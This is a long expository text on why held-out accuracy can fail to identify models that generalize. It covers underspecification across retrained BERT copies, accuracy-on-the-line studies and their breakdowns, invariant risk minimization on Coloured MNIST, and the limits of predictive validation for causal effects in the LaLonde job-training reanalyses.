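In language, the researchers measured how much each copy of a model relied on gender stereotypes about professions. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, five times from scratch, and then trained each of the five on specific tasks with 20 different seeds. On one task, deciding which of two people a pronoun refers to, all 100 copies scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then tested the copies on sentences that identified one person by profession, such as a doctor or a nurse, and whose wording made the right answer clear. They measured how much the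 pronoun's gender changed each copy's answer, and compared this with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the copies and had little relation to their accuracy. A developer could therefore have had a copy that relied less on the stereotype without losing accuracy.

### When the shortcut really does score better

A developer does not always have that option. In the third version of the cow and camel example, the background rule beat the shape rule by five points, so any procedure that maximizes the held-out score should end up with the background rule. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. They give the example of a skin cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious moles. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, so the most accurate model for those photographs has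 to use the ink. That model will do badly on patients no doctor has examined yet.

Retraining helps to tell the two failures apart. If the failure is structural, meaning the shortcut truly scores better, every well-trained copy should use the shortcut and fail in much the same way. If the procedure is underspecified, the copies will differ on new data, and some may do well. A developer can then use a stress test to choose among equally accurate copies, or add outside knowledge, as epidemiologists do for D. With a structural failure, no copy is both the most accurate and free of the shortcut, so the developer has to change the data or the training goal, for instance by looking for rules that hold in several environments.

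Retraining does not always reveal underspecification, though. The network that learned to tell stars from moons by their position might learn the same rule with every seed, even though a rule based on shape would score just as well. All the copies would then make the same predictions, and the developer could mistake an underspecified problem for a well-determined one. D'Amour and colleagues therefore describe their experiments as a conservative check, since changing the seed explores only a few of the models that a procedure could return.

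A copy that passes one stress test may fail others. In another BERT experiment, copies had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their results on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, so the best copy for sentences with spelling mistakes was often not the best for sentences with misleading word overlap. A stress test result applies only to the trained copy tested, because another copy with the same design and data may behave differently. A developer who uses a stress test to pick a copy also needs fresh examples to measure how good that copy is.

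### Accuracy on the line

The strongest reason not to read too much into the retraining experiments is that they deliberately compared models with almost equal held-out scores. Developers often choose between models whose scores differ by several points, and there is good evidence that the higher-scoring model is then the better choice.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test photographs for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had competed on the old test sets for about ten years, so the best models might have succeeded partly by fitting those particular photographs. Every model did worse on the new ones, by about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models hardly changed. The best ImageNet network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%,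 while AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. A straight line summarises the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The later models' advantage grew on the new photographs. Each point of advantage on the old test corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one, and to 1.69 on CIFAR-10. The advantage should have shrunk if these models had mainly fitted the old test photographs. Reusing a test set greatly inflated the scores in Dwork and colleagues' simulation, but it seems to have done little harm here. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reuse had inflated all the scores by the same amount.

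Recht and colleagues think the drop came mostly from small differences in how people selected the photographs. As in the original ImageNet, online workers had picked the candidate images that showed a given object. Accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set for images that 73% of workers had picked on average, but 2.1 points higher for images that 93% had picked. All the photographs came from the same pool and had correct labels. As in the ImageNot comparison, the ranking of the models carried over much better than their scores.

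Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern much more widely. They trained over 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour rules to the newest networks of the time, and compared each model's accuracy on data from its original source with its accuracy on data from a new one. They first rescaled the accuracies so the results could follow a straight line from 0 to 100%. A straight line then accounted for 99.7% of the variation between models on one remake of CIFAR-10, and for 98.4% on satellite images from later years. More training data, longer training and different settings moved models along the line but not off it.

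Recht and colleagues suggested a simple model of how such a line could arise, though they did not claim that it is the true explanation. Suppose each network has a single level of skill, s, and each image a single level of difficulty. The network's chance of being right depends on the gap between the two. If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy is

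accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A new test set changes μ and σ but leaves s alone. The more skilled network is then more accurate on every test set, and the rescaled accuracies lie on a line.

The most important assumption is that an image that is hard for one network is hard for all of them. A photograph of a cow on a beach violates this assumption because it is hard for a network that relies on the background but easy for one that relies on shape. A single number then can't describe a network's skill, and the networks' scores may no longer fall on the line.

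### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found such breaks themselves. The clearest was in Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph node tissue in which a model has to detect breast cancer that has spread. The images come from several hospitals, which stain and scan their slides differently. Among models that were 95% accurate at the original hospitals, accuracy at a new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

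They also proved, in a simplified mathematical setting, that the line appears when the shift moves the data in a random direction unrelated to the models. The line can disappear if someone who knows the models chooses the direction. D'Amour and colleagues had already constructed a small shift, for a simple type of network, that tripled one network's error and barely affected another with the same held-out error. A new hospital's stain may have a similar effect on a model that relies on the stain, even though nobody chose it to make the model fail.

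In these cases a higher held-out score is uninformative, but Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases in which higher scores on the old source went with lower scores on the new one. They took ten networks for Camelyon17 that differed in their seeds and repeatedly retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For most of the networks, longer training slightly raised accuracy at the old hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The trend was much clearer when they used a training method that pushes a group of models to rely on different features. They also found inverse relations in four of the five other datasets they tested.

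They argue that earlier studies missed these cases because of how those studies selected their models. They replotted their own results, keeping only the models trained for ten passes and putting all ten starting networks on one graph. The inverse relation disappeared, and the remaining models had similar scores at the old hospitals but widely varying scores at the new one. Many studies also discard every model whose held-out score is below the best, so they can never find a model that is somewhat less accurate on the old source but more accurate on the new one.

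This is a convincing criticism of the claim that inverse relations almost never occur in practice, but it doesn't show that they are common. Teney and colleagues say that their frequency is hard to estimate. Their result on Waterbirds is also less surprising than it looks, because the dataset consists of artificial images and its test set reverses the link between bird and background. A model that relies on the background is bound to do badly on that set. On Camelyon17, other researchers had used extra knowledge of the task to build models that beat the best of Teney and colleagues' models at both the old and new hospitals. The trade-off therefore came from ordinary training, and a better method could avoid it.

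### How an average can hide a reversal

A line can also hold for a new source as a whole but fail for part of it. In an invented example, three models classify 1,000 new photographs of cows and camels. The background matches the animal as usual in 900 photographs and is misleading in the other 100.

| Model | Held-out score | 900 usual photographs | 100 misleading photographs | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
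| A | 80% | 80% | 60% | 78.0% |
| B | 85% | 85% | 50% | 81.5% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 40% | 85.0% |

Across the three models, a higher held-out score goes with a higher average on the new photographs, and Model C is best on both. On the photographs with misleading backgrounds, the order is reversed and Model C does worst. If more than a third of the new photographs had misleading backgrounds, the overall order would reverse too. The relationship between the two scores therefore depends on the mix of photographs as much as on the models.

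Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets in real data. They trained up to 4,200 models on each old source and recorded which examples from the new source each model got right. They then used a program, OODSelect, to search for a subset of a given size on which models with higher held-out scores were less accurate. They checked each subset with models they had kept out of the search, to make sure the result was not specific to the models used in it.

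In one task, models trained on four collections of chest radiographs had to decide whether radiographs from a fifth showed any abnormality. The correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the new radiographs was 0.86 across all 71,433 of them, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. That subset had a higher proportion of radiographs with certain abnormalities of the lining around the lungs than the whole collection did. The researchers also found large subsets with an inverse relation in Camelyon17 and in a collection of online comments, but in a set of drawings and photographs of objects, the largest such subset was only about 6% of the new data.

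The subsets are not simply the hardest examples, since the correlation was close to zero on the examples that models most often got wrong. On random subsets, the correlation stayed strongly positive. The inverse relation also held when the researchers searched for subsets with one family of network designs and checked them with another, although its strength changed.

A small part of a subset can, however, cause an inverse relation across all of it. Suppose that all three models in the invented example get the same 400 of the usual photographs right. Adding these to the 100 misleading ones gives a subset of 500, on which models A, B and C score 92%, 90% and 88%. The relation is still perfectly inverse over half the collection, but only the original 100 photographs cause it. The figure of 55,000 radiographs therefore does not mean that better models did worse on most patients.

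Wrong labels could also produce an inverse relation, because a better model is more likely to recognise what a mislabelled radiograph really shows and so be marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested general models that link images with text, without training them on the old source. Among these models, accuracy on the old source and accuracy on the selected radiographs rose together, with a correlation of 0.94. If wrong labels were the main cause, the better general models should also have lost points, so this result counts somewhat against that explanation. It is not decisive, because those models may have seen the public datasets, including the labels, in their earlier training.

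### What the line says about benchmarks

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) question the benchmarks used to test methods for keeping models from relying on spurious correlations. Ordinary training often does as well on these benchmarks as the special methods do. The researchers argue that in most of the benchmarks the harmful correlations don't change enough between the old source and the new one, so the result need not mean that the methods are useless. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on a spurious feature, and show that the line (the strong correlation between accuracy on the old source and accuracy on the new one) disappears when those conditions hold. A benchmark with a strong line is therefore a poor test of whether a model has avoided shortcuts.

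They recommend that researchers prefer benchmarks without a strong line, and look for natural events, such as a pandemic, that disrupt old correlations. This is sensible for comparing methods, but such benchmarks can't be used to estimate how often shortcuts cause trouble in general, since researchers would have chosen them because the line fails. Miller and colleagues' many straight lines remain good evidence that, for a range of ordinary shifts, the model with the higher held-out score also does better on average on the shifted data. But a model can stay on the line without learning the right features, if it relies on a shortcut that works equally well on both datasets.

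The same doubt applies to language. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared datasets that researchers use to test question-answering models on data from new sources, and found that the datasets differ greatly in how well they reveal known shortcuts.

### When a better held-out score is good evidence

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes two kinds of distribution shift identified in earlier work. In a diversity shift, the new inputs are of a kind missing from the training data, but the process that produces the labels is the same. In a correlation shift, which is the more obvious danger, a spurious correlation from the training data changes or reverses.

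A diversity shift can be just as bad, though. The later weeks of the epidemic follow the same equations as the early ones, with the same β and D, and differ only in that fewer people are still susceptible. Yet two models with equal scores on the early weeks predict very different peaks. Even when we know the process hasn't changed, we can't predict new data reliably if the old data left part of that process undetermined.

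A better held-out score is most informative under three conditions. First, the gap between the models is large compared with the differences between retrained copies. Second, the new data comes from a source much like the old one, or from one where somebody has already tested a varied set of models and found that their scores on the two sources fall close to a line. Third, the developer cares about average accuracy, and there is no group of cases on which failure would be especially harmful. Someone choosing between AlexNet and a network that scores 26 points higher on ImageNet, for use on similar photographs, meets all three conditions and should choose the higher-scoring network. A clinic choosing between ten retrained copies of a retinal network for use with a new camera meets neither of the first two.

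The clinic would learn more from about 200 labelled photographs taken with its own camera. The margin of error, roughly ten points, would be too wide to rank ten similar copies, but a test of that size would easily distinguish a Camelyon17 model that falls to 50% accuracy at a new hospital from one that stays at 95%. To measure accuracy for a particular group, such as patients with a collapsed lung and no chest drain, the developer needs test examples from that group.

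## Coloured digits: looking for the rule that holds in every environment

Retraining does not help when a shortcut scores better than the right rule. One response is to keep data from different sources, called environments, separate and look for a rule that works the same way in all of them. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues developed a way to train neural networks to find such a rule and tried it on an artificial dataset, Coloured MNIST.

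### A dataset in which the wrong rule scores higher

MNIST is a widely used collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another, then flipped each label with 25% probability. They also coloured every digit red or green. The colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

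Because the flips were random, a rule that identifies the shape perfectly is right 75% of the time in every environment. The colour rule does better in training and far worse in the test.

| Rule | 90% environment | 80% environment | Both, pooled | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |

A developer who pools the two training environments and holds out part of the data will therefore choose the colour rule, which scores ten points higher than the shape rule. Combining the cues does not help, because when they disagree the odds are 17 to 9 that colour is right, so the combined rule follows colour. Training for the worst case doesn't help either, because the colour rule scores 80% even in its worst training environment, compared with 75% for the shape rule.

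The colour rule's accuracy differs between the two training environments, while the shape rule's accuracy is the same in both. Shuffling the environments together before splitting the data discards this clue.

The table shows what Arjovsky and colleagues' networks achieved.

| Training method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
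| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

No rule can be expected to score above 85% on fresh images from the training environments, so the ordinary network's training accuracy of 87.4% shows that it also fitted some noise. But its main problem was that it relied on colour. The new method scored about 17 points lower than the ordinary network in training and about 50 points higher in the test. The greyscale network did better still, but only because someone already knew that colour was the problem and removed it. The new method required only a record of which environment each image came from.

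The flipped labels give colour its advantage over shape. Without them, the shape rule would score 100% in every environment, and ordinary training would be much less likely to produce a model that uses colour.

### Keeping the variables whose relation to the outcome is stable

The idea came from statistics. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed a way to find the direct causes of an outcome Y among a list of measured variables. They assume that some set of variables S* satisfies

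Yᵉ = g(Xᵉ_S*, εᵉ)

in every environment e. The variables X can be distributed differently in each environment, but the function g and the distribution of the noise ε must stay the same, and the noise must be independent of the variables in S*. The direct causes of Y satisfy this assumption if nobody has intervened on Y itself and no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes.

Invariant causal prediction tests every set of variables and rejects any set whose relation to Y differs between environments. It then reports only the variables that appear in every remaining set.

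In an invented example, rain affects a region's harvest, and the harvest affects how many lorries leave the farms. The harvest equals the rain plus noise, and the number of lorries equals the harvest plus noise. Rain, harvest and lorries are all measured as deviations from their averages, and both noise terms have variance 1. Regions A and B differ only in the variance of rain, which is 1 in A and 4 in B. The table gives the best linear prediction of the harvest from each set of variables, with its average squared error in brackets.

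| Variables used | Region A | Region B | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (2) | 0 (5) | No |
| Rain | rain (1) | rain (1) | Yes |
| Lorries | 0.67 × lorries (0.67) | 0.83 × lorries (0.83) | No |
| Rain and lorries | 0.5 × rain + 0.5 × lorries (0.5) | 0.5 × rain + 0.5 × lorries (0.5) | Yes |

Two sets pass, and rain is the only variable in both, so the method returns rain. The larger set, rain and lorries, predicts the harvest twice as accurately, so a developer choosing by held-out error would pick it. It passes only because lorries depend on the harvest in the same way in both regions. In a region C, where rain has variance 1 but the lorry noise has variance 3, the best prediction becomes 0.75 × rain + 0.25 × lorries. With data from all three regions, only rain alone would pass.

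Real data are limited, so each test can make mistakes. If each test wrongly rejects a stable set with a probability of at most α, the reported set Ŝ satisfies

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

S* is one of the sets tested, and it survives with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it survives, every variable common to all surviving sets belongs to S*. With α at 5%, the method therefore reports a variable outside S* at most 5% of the time.

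The guarantee does not cover causes that the method misses. With only one environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and the method reports no causes. It would also report none on Coloured MNIST, even if it were given shape and colour as ready-made variables, because the two labels are equally common in both training environments and a prediction that uses neither variable is therefore stable too.

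Peters and colleagues proved that the method can find all the direct causes in linear models with normally distributed noise if the environments differ enough. One sufficient condition is that, for every variable except Y, some environment changes that variable alone. In simulations of 100 scenarios, the method kept false reports within the guaranteed 5% limit, while every competing method had an error rate of 40% or more in some scenarios. Because the method is cautious, though, it was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 scenarios, compared with 54 for a competitor called LiNGAM.

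### From measured variables to images

Invariant causal prediction is hard to apply to images. Twenty variables already have about a million subsets, and an image has far more pixels than that. Nor is it plausible that a single pixel causes a label. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore let the network learn its own features. They write Φ for the part of the network that turns an image into features, w for the classifier that turns features into a prediction, and Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e, a measure of prediction error. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) solves

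minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w ∈ arg min Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over w̄, for every training environment e

The method looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every training environment, and among those, for the features that predict best. Colour fails the first condition because its best classifier changes between environments. Where colour matches the label 90% of the time, the best classifier gives odds of 9 to 1 for the label that the colour suggests, but where it matches 80% of the time, the best odds are 4 to 1. For shape, the best odds are 3 to 1 in both environments.

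This problem is difficult to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues used an approximation, IRMv1, in which Φ produces the prediction itself:

minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here w is a number that multiplies the network's output. The gradient measures how much the loss in an environment would change if all the predictions became slightly more or less confident. If a network relies on colour and settles on odds between 4 to 1 and 9 to 1, its predictions will be too confident in one environment and not confident enough in the other, so the penalty is above zero in both. The developer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training.

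Arjovsky and colleagues proved that features which predict the label in the same way across the training environments also do so in all others, but only for linear models with enough varied environments. They could not extend the proof to nonlinear models such as neural networks. The Coloured MNIST result is therefore experimental evidence that the method can work, but it does not guarantee that the method will work on other data.

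### When a shortcut looks stable

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments the method needs. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while others, called environmental features, have a relation that varies between environments. They gave the learner unlimited data from each environment, so small samples could not explain a failure. If the images depend linearly on both kinds of feature, the best solution to the IRM problem ignores the environmental features only when there are more environments than environmental features.

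For example, suppose colour and brightness are both environmental features, with the same amount of noise everywhere. For a given label, the colour and brightness signals average 3 and 1 in one environment, and 1 and 3 in another. Their sum averages 4 in both, so the same classifier on the sum is best in both. A network that uses the sum meets the IRM condition and predicts better than one that ignores it. But in a new environment where both signals change sign, the network would predict the wrong label from the sum. A third training environment with average signals of 2 and 0 would have shown that the sum varies between environments, because it averages 2 there.

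Coloured MNIST is an easy case by this count, because it has two environments and one environmental feature. Photographs from different countries or hospitals can differ in far more ways than there are countries or hospitals in the dataset.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a network that uses only the stable features on inputs like those in the training environments and all the features on other inputs. Like the grue hypothesis, it agrees with its rival on everything observed so far. The IRMv1 penalty for this network is tiny when there are many environmental features. In environments far enough from the training ones, the network behaves like an ordinarily trained one on almost every input, and if the environmental correlations reverse strongly enough, it can be wrong on about 97% of inputs.

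Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the method does not fundamentally improve on ordinary training in this setting. This conclusion goes further than their proof, which shows that the IRMv1 objective allows such a network but not that training would find it. On Coloured MNIST, training found a much better network. Even so, a low penalty does not guarantee that a network will work in a very different environment.

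*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) showed that the approximation, IRMv1, can miss the natural stable rule even in very simple problems, and can then do worse than ordinary training in new environments. Choe, Ham and Park extended the Coloured MNIST experiment in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) and found that IRMv1 works better when the misleading correlation varies more between training environments. It would therefore probably help a developer less with data from two similar hospitals than with data from two very different ones.

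### Choosing a model for an unknown environment

A developer who uses IRMv1 still has to choose λ and other settings, such as the learning rate. In ordinary training, the developer would pick the settings with the best held-out score. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) compared three ways of choosing settings. Lopez-Paz had also helped propose IRM. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times. The table gives the average accuracy in the reversed-colour environment of Coloured MNIST.

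| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 10.0% | 23.1% |
| Held-out images from the test environment | 28.7% | 58.5% |

This happens mostly because the colour rule scores 85% on held-out images from the training environments, while the shape rule scores 75%. Choosing by these scores, the developer discards the settings that made IRM work.

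Leaving out one environment at a time has the same flaw here. A colour rule learned in the 90% environment scores 80% in the other, and one learned in the 80% environment scores 90%, so the average is again 85%. Leaving out one of the two training environments also leaves IRM with only one, so it has nothing to compare. The 23.1% in the table has a standard error of 10.7 points, so it is weak evidence of any improvement.

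IRM scores about 30 points higher than ordinary training in the test environment, so it did produce useful networks. But the developer needs labelled images from that environment to recognise them and to see that the shape rule is better, and a developer who has such images no longer faces an unknown environment. With 100 of them, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 14 points at 95% confidence, which is narrow enough to tell a rule that scores 10% from one that scores 75%. The developer could also add the images to the training data.

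Another option is to choose the network whose accuracy varies least between the training environments. That would favour shape over colour, but a network that gives the same answer for every image is just as stable, scoring about 50% in both environments. The developer must decide how much accuracy to give up for stability, and the right amount depends on how different the new environment will be. In the first version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote that choosing the settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. They argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

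They also compared 14 training methods on seven image datasets. When they chose settings on the training environments, ordinary training averaged 66.6% accuracy, IRM 65.4% and the best method, CORAL, 67.5%. When they chose settings by leaving out one environment at a time, CORAL's lead was 1.8 points, but no method's improvement over ordinary training was statistically significant. *ERM++* (2023) later reported that more carefully tuned ordinary training outperformed all the recent specialised methods on the same collection of datasets.

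These results are a good reason to try careful ordinary training first. They are weaker evidence against invariance, because in six of the seven datasets the environments differ mainly in how the images look, for example photographs and sketches. A shortcut whose reliability changes between environments, as colour's does, may matter little in those datasets. Salaudeen and colleagues made a similar criticism of benchmarks that show accuracy on the line.

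### What a stable relation can establish

The clearest recent progress has been with measured variables. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on the environments, the direct causes of an outcome are the only minimal stable set, meaning one from which no variable can be removed without losing stability. Larger sets that include the direct causes can also pass the stability test, as rain and lorries did in regions A and B. Such sets passed in simulations with eight variables and samples of 1,000, as the theory predicts. An investigator looking for causes should therefore choose the smallest stable set, even if a larger one predicts better.

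*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) requires environments in which the relation becomes unstable if a true predictor is left out or a spurious one is added. Spurious predictors must also not compensate exactly for omitted true ones. Regions A and B fail the requirement about adding a predictor, because the relation stays stable when lorries are added to rain. Coloured MNIST fails the requirement about leaving one out, because a prediction that uses neither shape nor colour is stable. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) reviews IRM and five other methods and concludes that they generally need sufficiently varied interventions to guarantee finding the causes.

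The number of environments can be small if the assumptions are strong. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) examines how few environments can determine a whole causal graph, the diagram of which variables directly affect which others. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that a base environment and two more are enough if the graph has no loops, the mechanisms stay the same in every environment, and the measurements and the noise terms determine each other exactly. This theorem is about measured variables, while Rosenfeld and colleagues studied features hidden inside the data, so the two results do not contradict each other.

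Predicting well in a new environment is a different goal from finding causes. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) studies how many environments a learner must see to do well in a new one drawn at random from the same distribution. This setup applies the i.i.d. assumption to environments instead of examples. The assumption may be reasonable for the next hospital in a large network of similar hospitals, but it doesn't cover an environment outside that distribution, such as the one with reversed colours.

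A change between environments is therefore stronger evidence than the lack of one. If the mechanism is the same everywhere, a relation that changes cannot be the full mechanism. But a relation that stays the same may be either the mechanism or a shortcut that works in all the environments, as chest drains do in every hospital.

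## A job-training programme: why accurate predictions do not validate a causal effect

Comparing environments can suggest which variables are causes, but a randomised experiment measures an effect directly. The National Supported Work Demonstration, an American employment programme of the mid-1970s, was run as such an experiment. It gave jobs lasting 9 to 18 months to people who struggled to find work, such as long-term welfare recipients, former offenders and school dropouts. Its administrators chose at random which qualified applicants got a place. *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) used the results to check the methods economists relied on when they had no experiment.

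### The experiment and its substitutes

In 1975, before the programme, the men who got a place earned $3,066 on average and the men in the control group earned $3,027. In 1978, after it, the trainees earned $5,976 and the controls $5,090. Because places were assigned at random, the difference of $886 is an unbiased estimate of the programme's effect. The same comparison for women gave $851. These benchmarks are not very precise. The men's estimate has a standard error of $476, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −$50 to $1,820.

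LaLonde then set the control group aside and compared the trainees with men from two national surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have done. The surveys were the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). The table shows the estimated effect on men's annual earnings for four of his methods.

| Method | Experimental controls | PSID men | CPS men |
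|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in 1978 earnings | $886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| The same, adjusted for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Difference in earnings growth since 1975 | $847 | $425 | $1,714 |
| Adjusted for all recorded variables, including 1975 earnings | $662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |

The choice of method hardly affected the estimates based on the experimental controls, but it greatly affected those based on the survey groups, most of which had the wrong sign. The PSID men had earned six times as much as the trainees in 1975, so the first row is no surprise. But even after adjusting for everything on record, an economist would have concluded that the programme reduced each man's earnings by over $800 a year.

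The third row comes closest, but LaLonde thought economists would have had good reasons to reject it. The trainees were younger than the survey men, and young men's earnings usually grow faster. The trainees' earnings had also dipped just before they joined, and would probably have recovered without the training. When he adjusted the growth comparison for age, the estimates fell to −$749 and $195.

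Economists could choose between such estimates by looking at earnings in 1975, before anyone in the sample had received training. A sound method should find no difference between the groups in that year. For women, this test could point to the worse estimate. One comparison group failed it by about $1,500 but gave an estimate of $870, only $19 from the benchmark. Another, made up of 118 women on welfare and out of work, passed easily but gave an estimate about $2,100 too high. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reports that goodness of fit was no better a guide.

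### Two reanalyses

Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, argued that LaLonde's methods failed because they compared the trainees with very different people. They estimated each man's propensity score, the probability that someone with his recorded characteristics was a trainee rather than a survey member, and compared only men with similar scores. This ruled out most of the survey men. For example, 12,611 of the 15,992 CPS men had a lower score than any trainee.

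They also used only participants whose 1974 earnings were available, 185 trainees and 260 controls. The experimental estimate for these men was $1,794, twice LaLonde's figure, because the subset had a higher proportion of men who had joined early or had been out of work. An experiment measures the average effect on the people in it, which can differ from the effect on others.

Dehejia and Wahba's estimates from the survey groups ranged from $1,473 to $1,774, close to the benchmark, though their standard errors ranged from roughly $750 to $2,200. This closeness depended on including the 1974 earnings. Without them, one of their methods gave estimates between −$1,023 and $482 for the PSID groups and between $1,234 and $1,588 for the CPS groups. Dehejia and Wahba point out that an economist who has no benchmark can treat this kind of disagreement between the two sets of groups as a sign that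 an important variable is missing.

Imbens and Xu repeated the analysis with ten methods, including several based on machine learning. Once they had restricted the data to comparable men, the methods largely agreed. With the CPS men, the estimates centred on the experimental figure. With the PSID men, they were all negative, while the experimental figure for the matching trainees was $306. However, the samples were too small to establish that this difference was real.

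Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test by estimating the programme's effect on 1975 earnings. The true effect is zero because the training came later, but every method produced a large negative estimate with both survey groups. This failure removes a reason to trust the main estimates. It doesn't prove them wrong, because the test had to leave 1975 earnings and employment out of the adjustment, and adjusting for those variables may be what makes the main estimates sound. Imbens and Xu suspect that the close match in the CPS data gave researchers false confidence. The average also hid large errors for particular kinds of trainee. Estimated effects ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the full CPS group, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment.

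They do not conclude that economists always need an experiment. A study of lottery winners, which had data on six years of earnings before the win, passed the same kind of placebo test.

### The outcome nobody sees

Each man in these studies has two potential outcomes: his 1978 earnings with the programme, Y(1), and without it, Y(0). The effect on him is Y(1) − Y(0). If W is 1 for trainees and 0 for everyone else, the earnings on record are

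Y = W × Y(1) + (1 − W) × Y(0)

so the data contain one potential outcome for each man and never both.

Testing a model on held-out men does not validate its estimate of the programme's effect. We can check its predictions of earnings with training against held-out trainees, and its predictions of earnings without training against held-out survey members, but neither check shows whether the difference between the two predictions is right for anyone. Suppose a model predicts $5,976 for every trainee and $21,542 for every PSID man. Both predictions would be right on average for held-out men from the same groups, yet the difference of about −$15,600 is far from the programme's effect.

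The average effect on the trainees is

E[Y(1) | W = 1] − E[Y(0) | W = 1]

The first term is what the trainees earned, and the second is what they would have earned without the programme. In an experiment, the control group's average estimates the second term because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. Without an experiment, economists use untrained people with the same recorded characteristics. This requires unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, who received training is unrelated to what they would have earned without it. It also requires overlap, which means that every kind of trainee has untrained counterparts. Economists can check overlap in the data, but they cannot check unconfoundedness directly because it concerns what trainees would have earned without the programme, which nobody observes.

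### Three models that no prediction can separate

Unlimited data would not solve the problem, as an example with two variables shows. X affects Y in model A, whereas Y affects X in model B.

- Model A: X is standard normal, and Y = 0.8X + normal noise with variance 0.36.
- Model B: Y is standard normal, and X = 0.8Y + normal noise with variance 0.36.

In model A, the variance of Y is 0.8² + 0.36 = 1, and the covariance of X and Y is 0.8. In model B, the variance of X is 0.8² + 0.36 = 1, and the covariance is again 0.8. In both models, X and Y are therefore jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.8, so their joint distribution is the same. The best prediction of Y is 0.8X in either case, with an average squared error of 0.36, and no held-out score or cross-validation can favour one model over the other.

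Suppose someone sets X to 1. This intervention replaces the equation for X and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In model A, Y becomes 0.8 plus noise, so its mean is 0.8. In model B, Y does not depend on X, so its mean stays at 0.

A hidden variable can even give the effect of X on Y the opposite sign from their observed association. In model C, a hidden standard normal variable U determines X exactly, so X = U, and Y = −0.5X + 1.3U plus the same noise as before. In observed data U always equals X, so Y = 0.8X + noise, just as in model A. But setting X to 1 leaves the mean of U at 0, so the mean of Y falls to −0.5. Someone who raised X because X and Y rise together in the data would lower Y.

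A and B tie only when the noise is normal. If the noise is not normal and there are no hidden variables, a linear equation with independent noise fits in only one direction. The LiNGAM method uses this to infer which variable is the cause. LiNGAM would not help separate A from C, because they match whatever the shape of the noise.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that this is the normal situation. They follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in sorting questions into three levels: what we can expect to see, what would happen if we did something, and what would have happened in a particular case if we had acted differently. Under their causal hierarchy theorem, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the next level unanswered for almost all causal models. "Almost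 all" means that a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between the first two levels, so for every causal model there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

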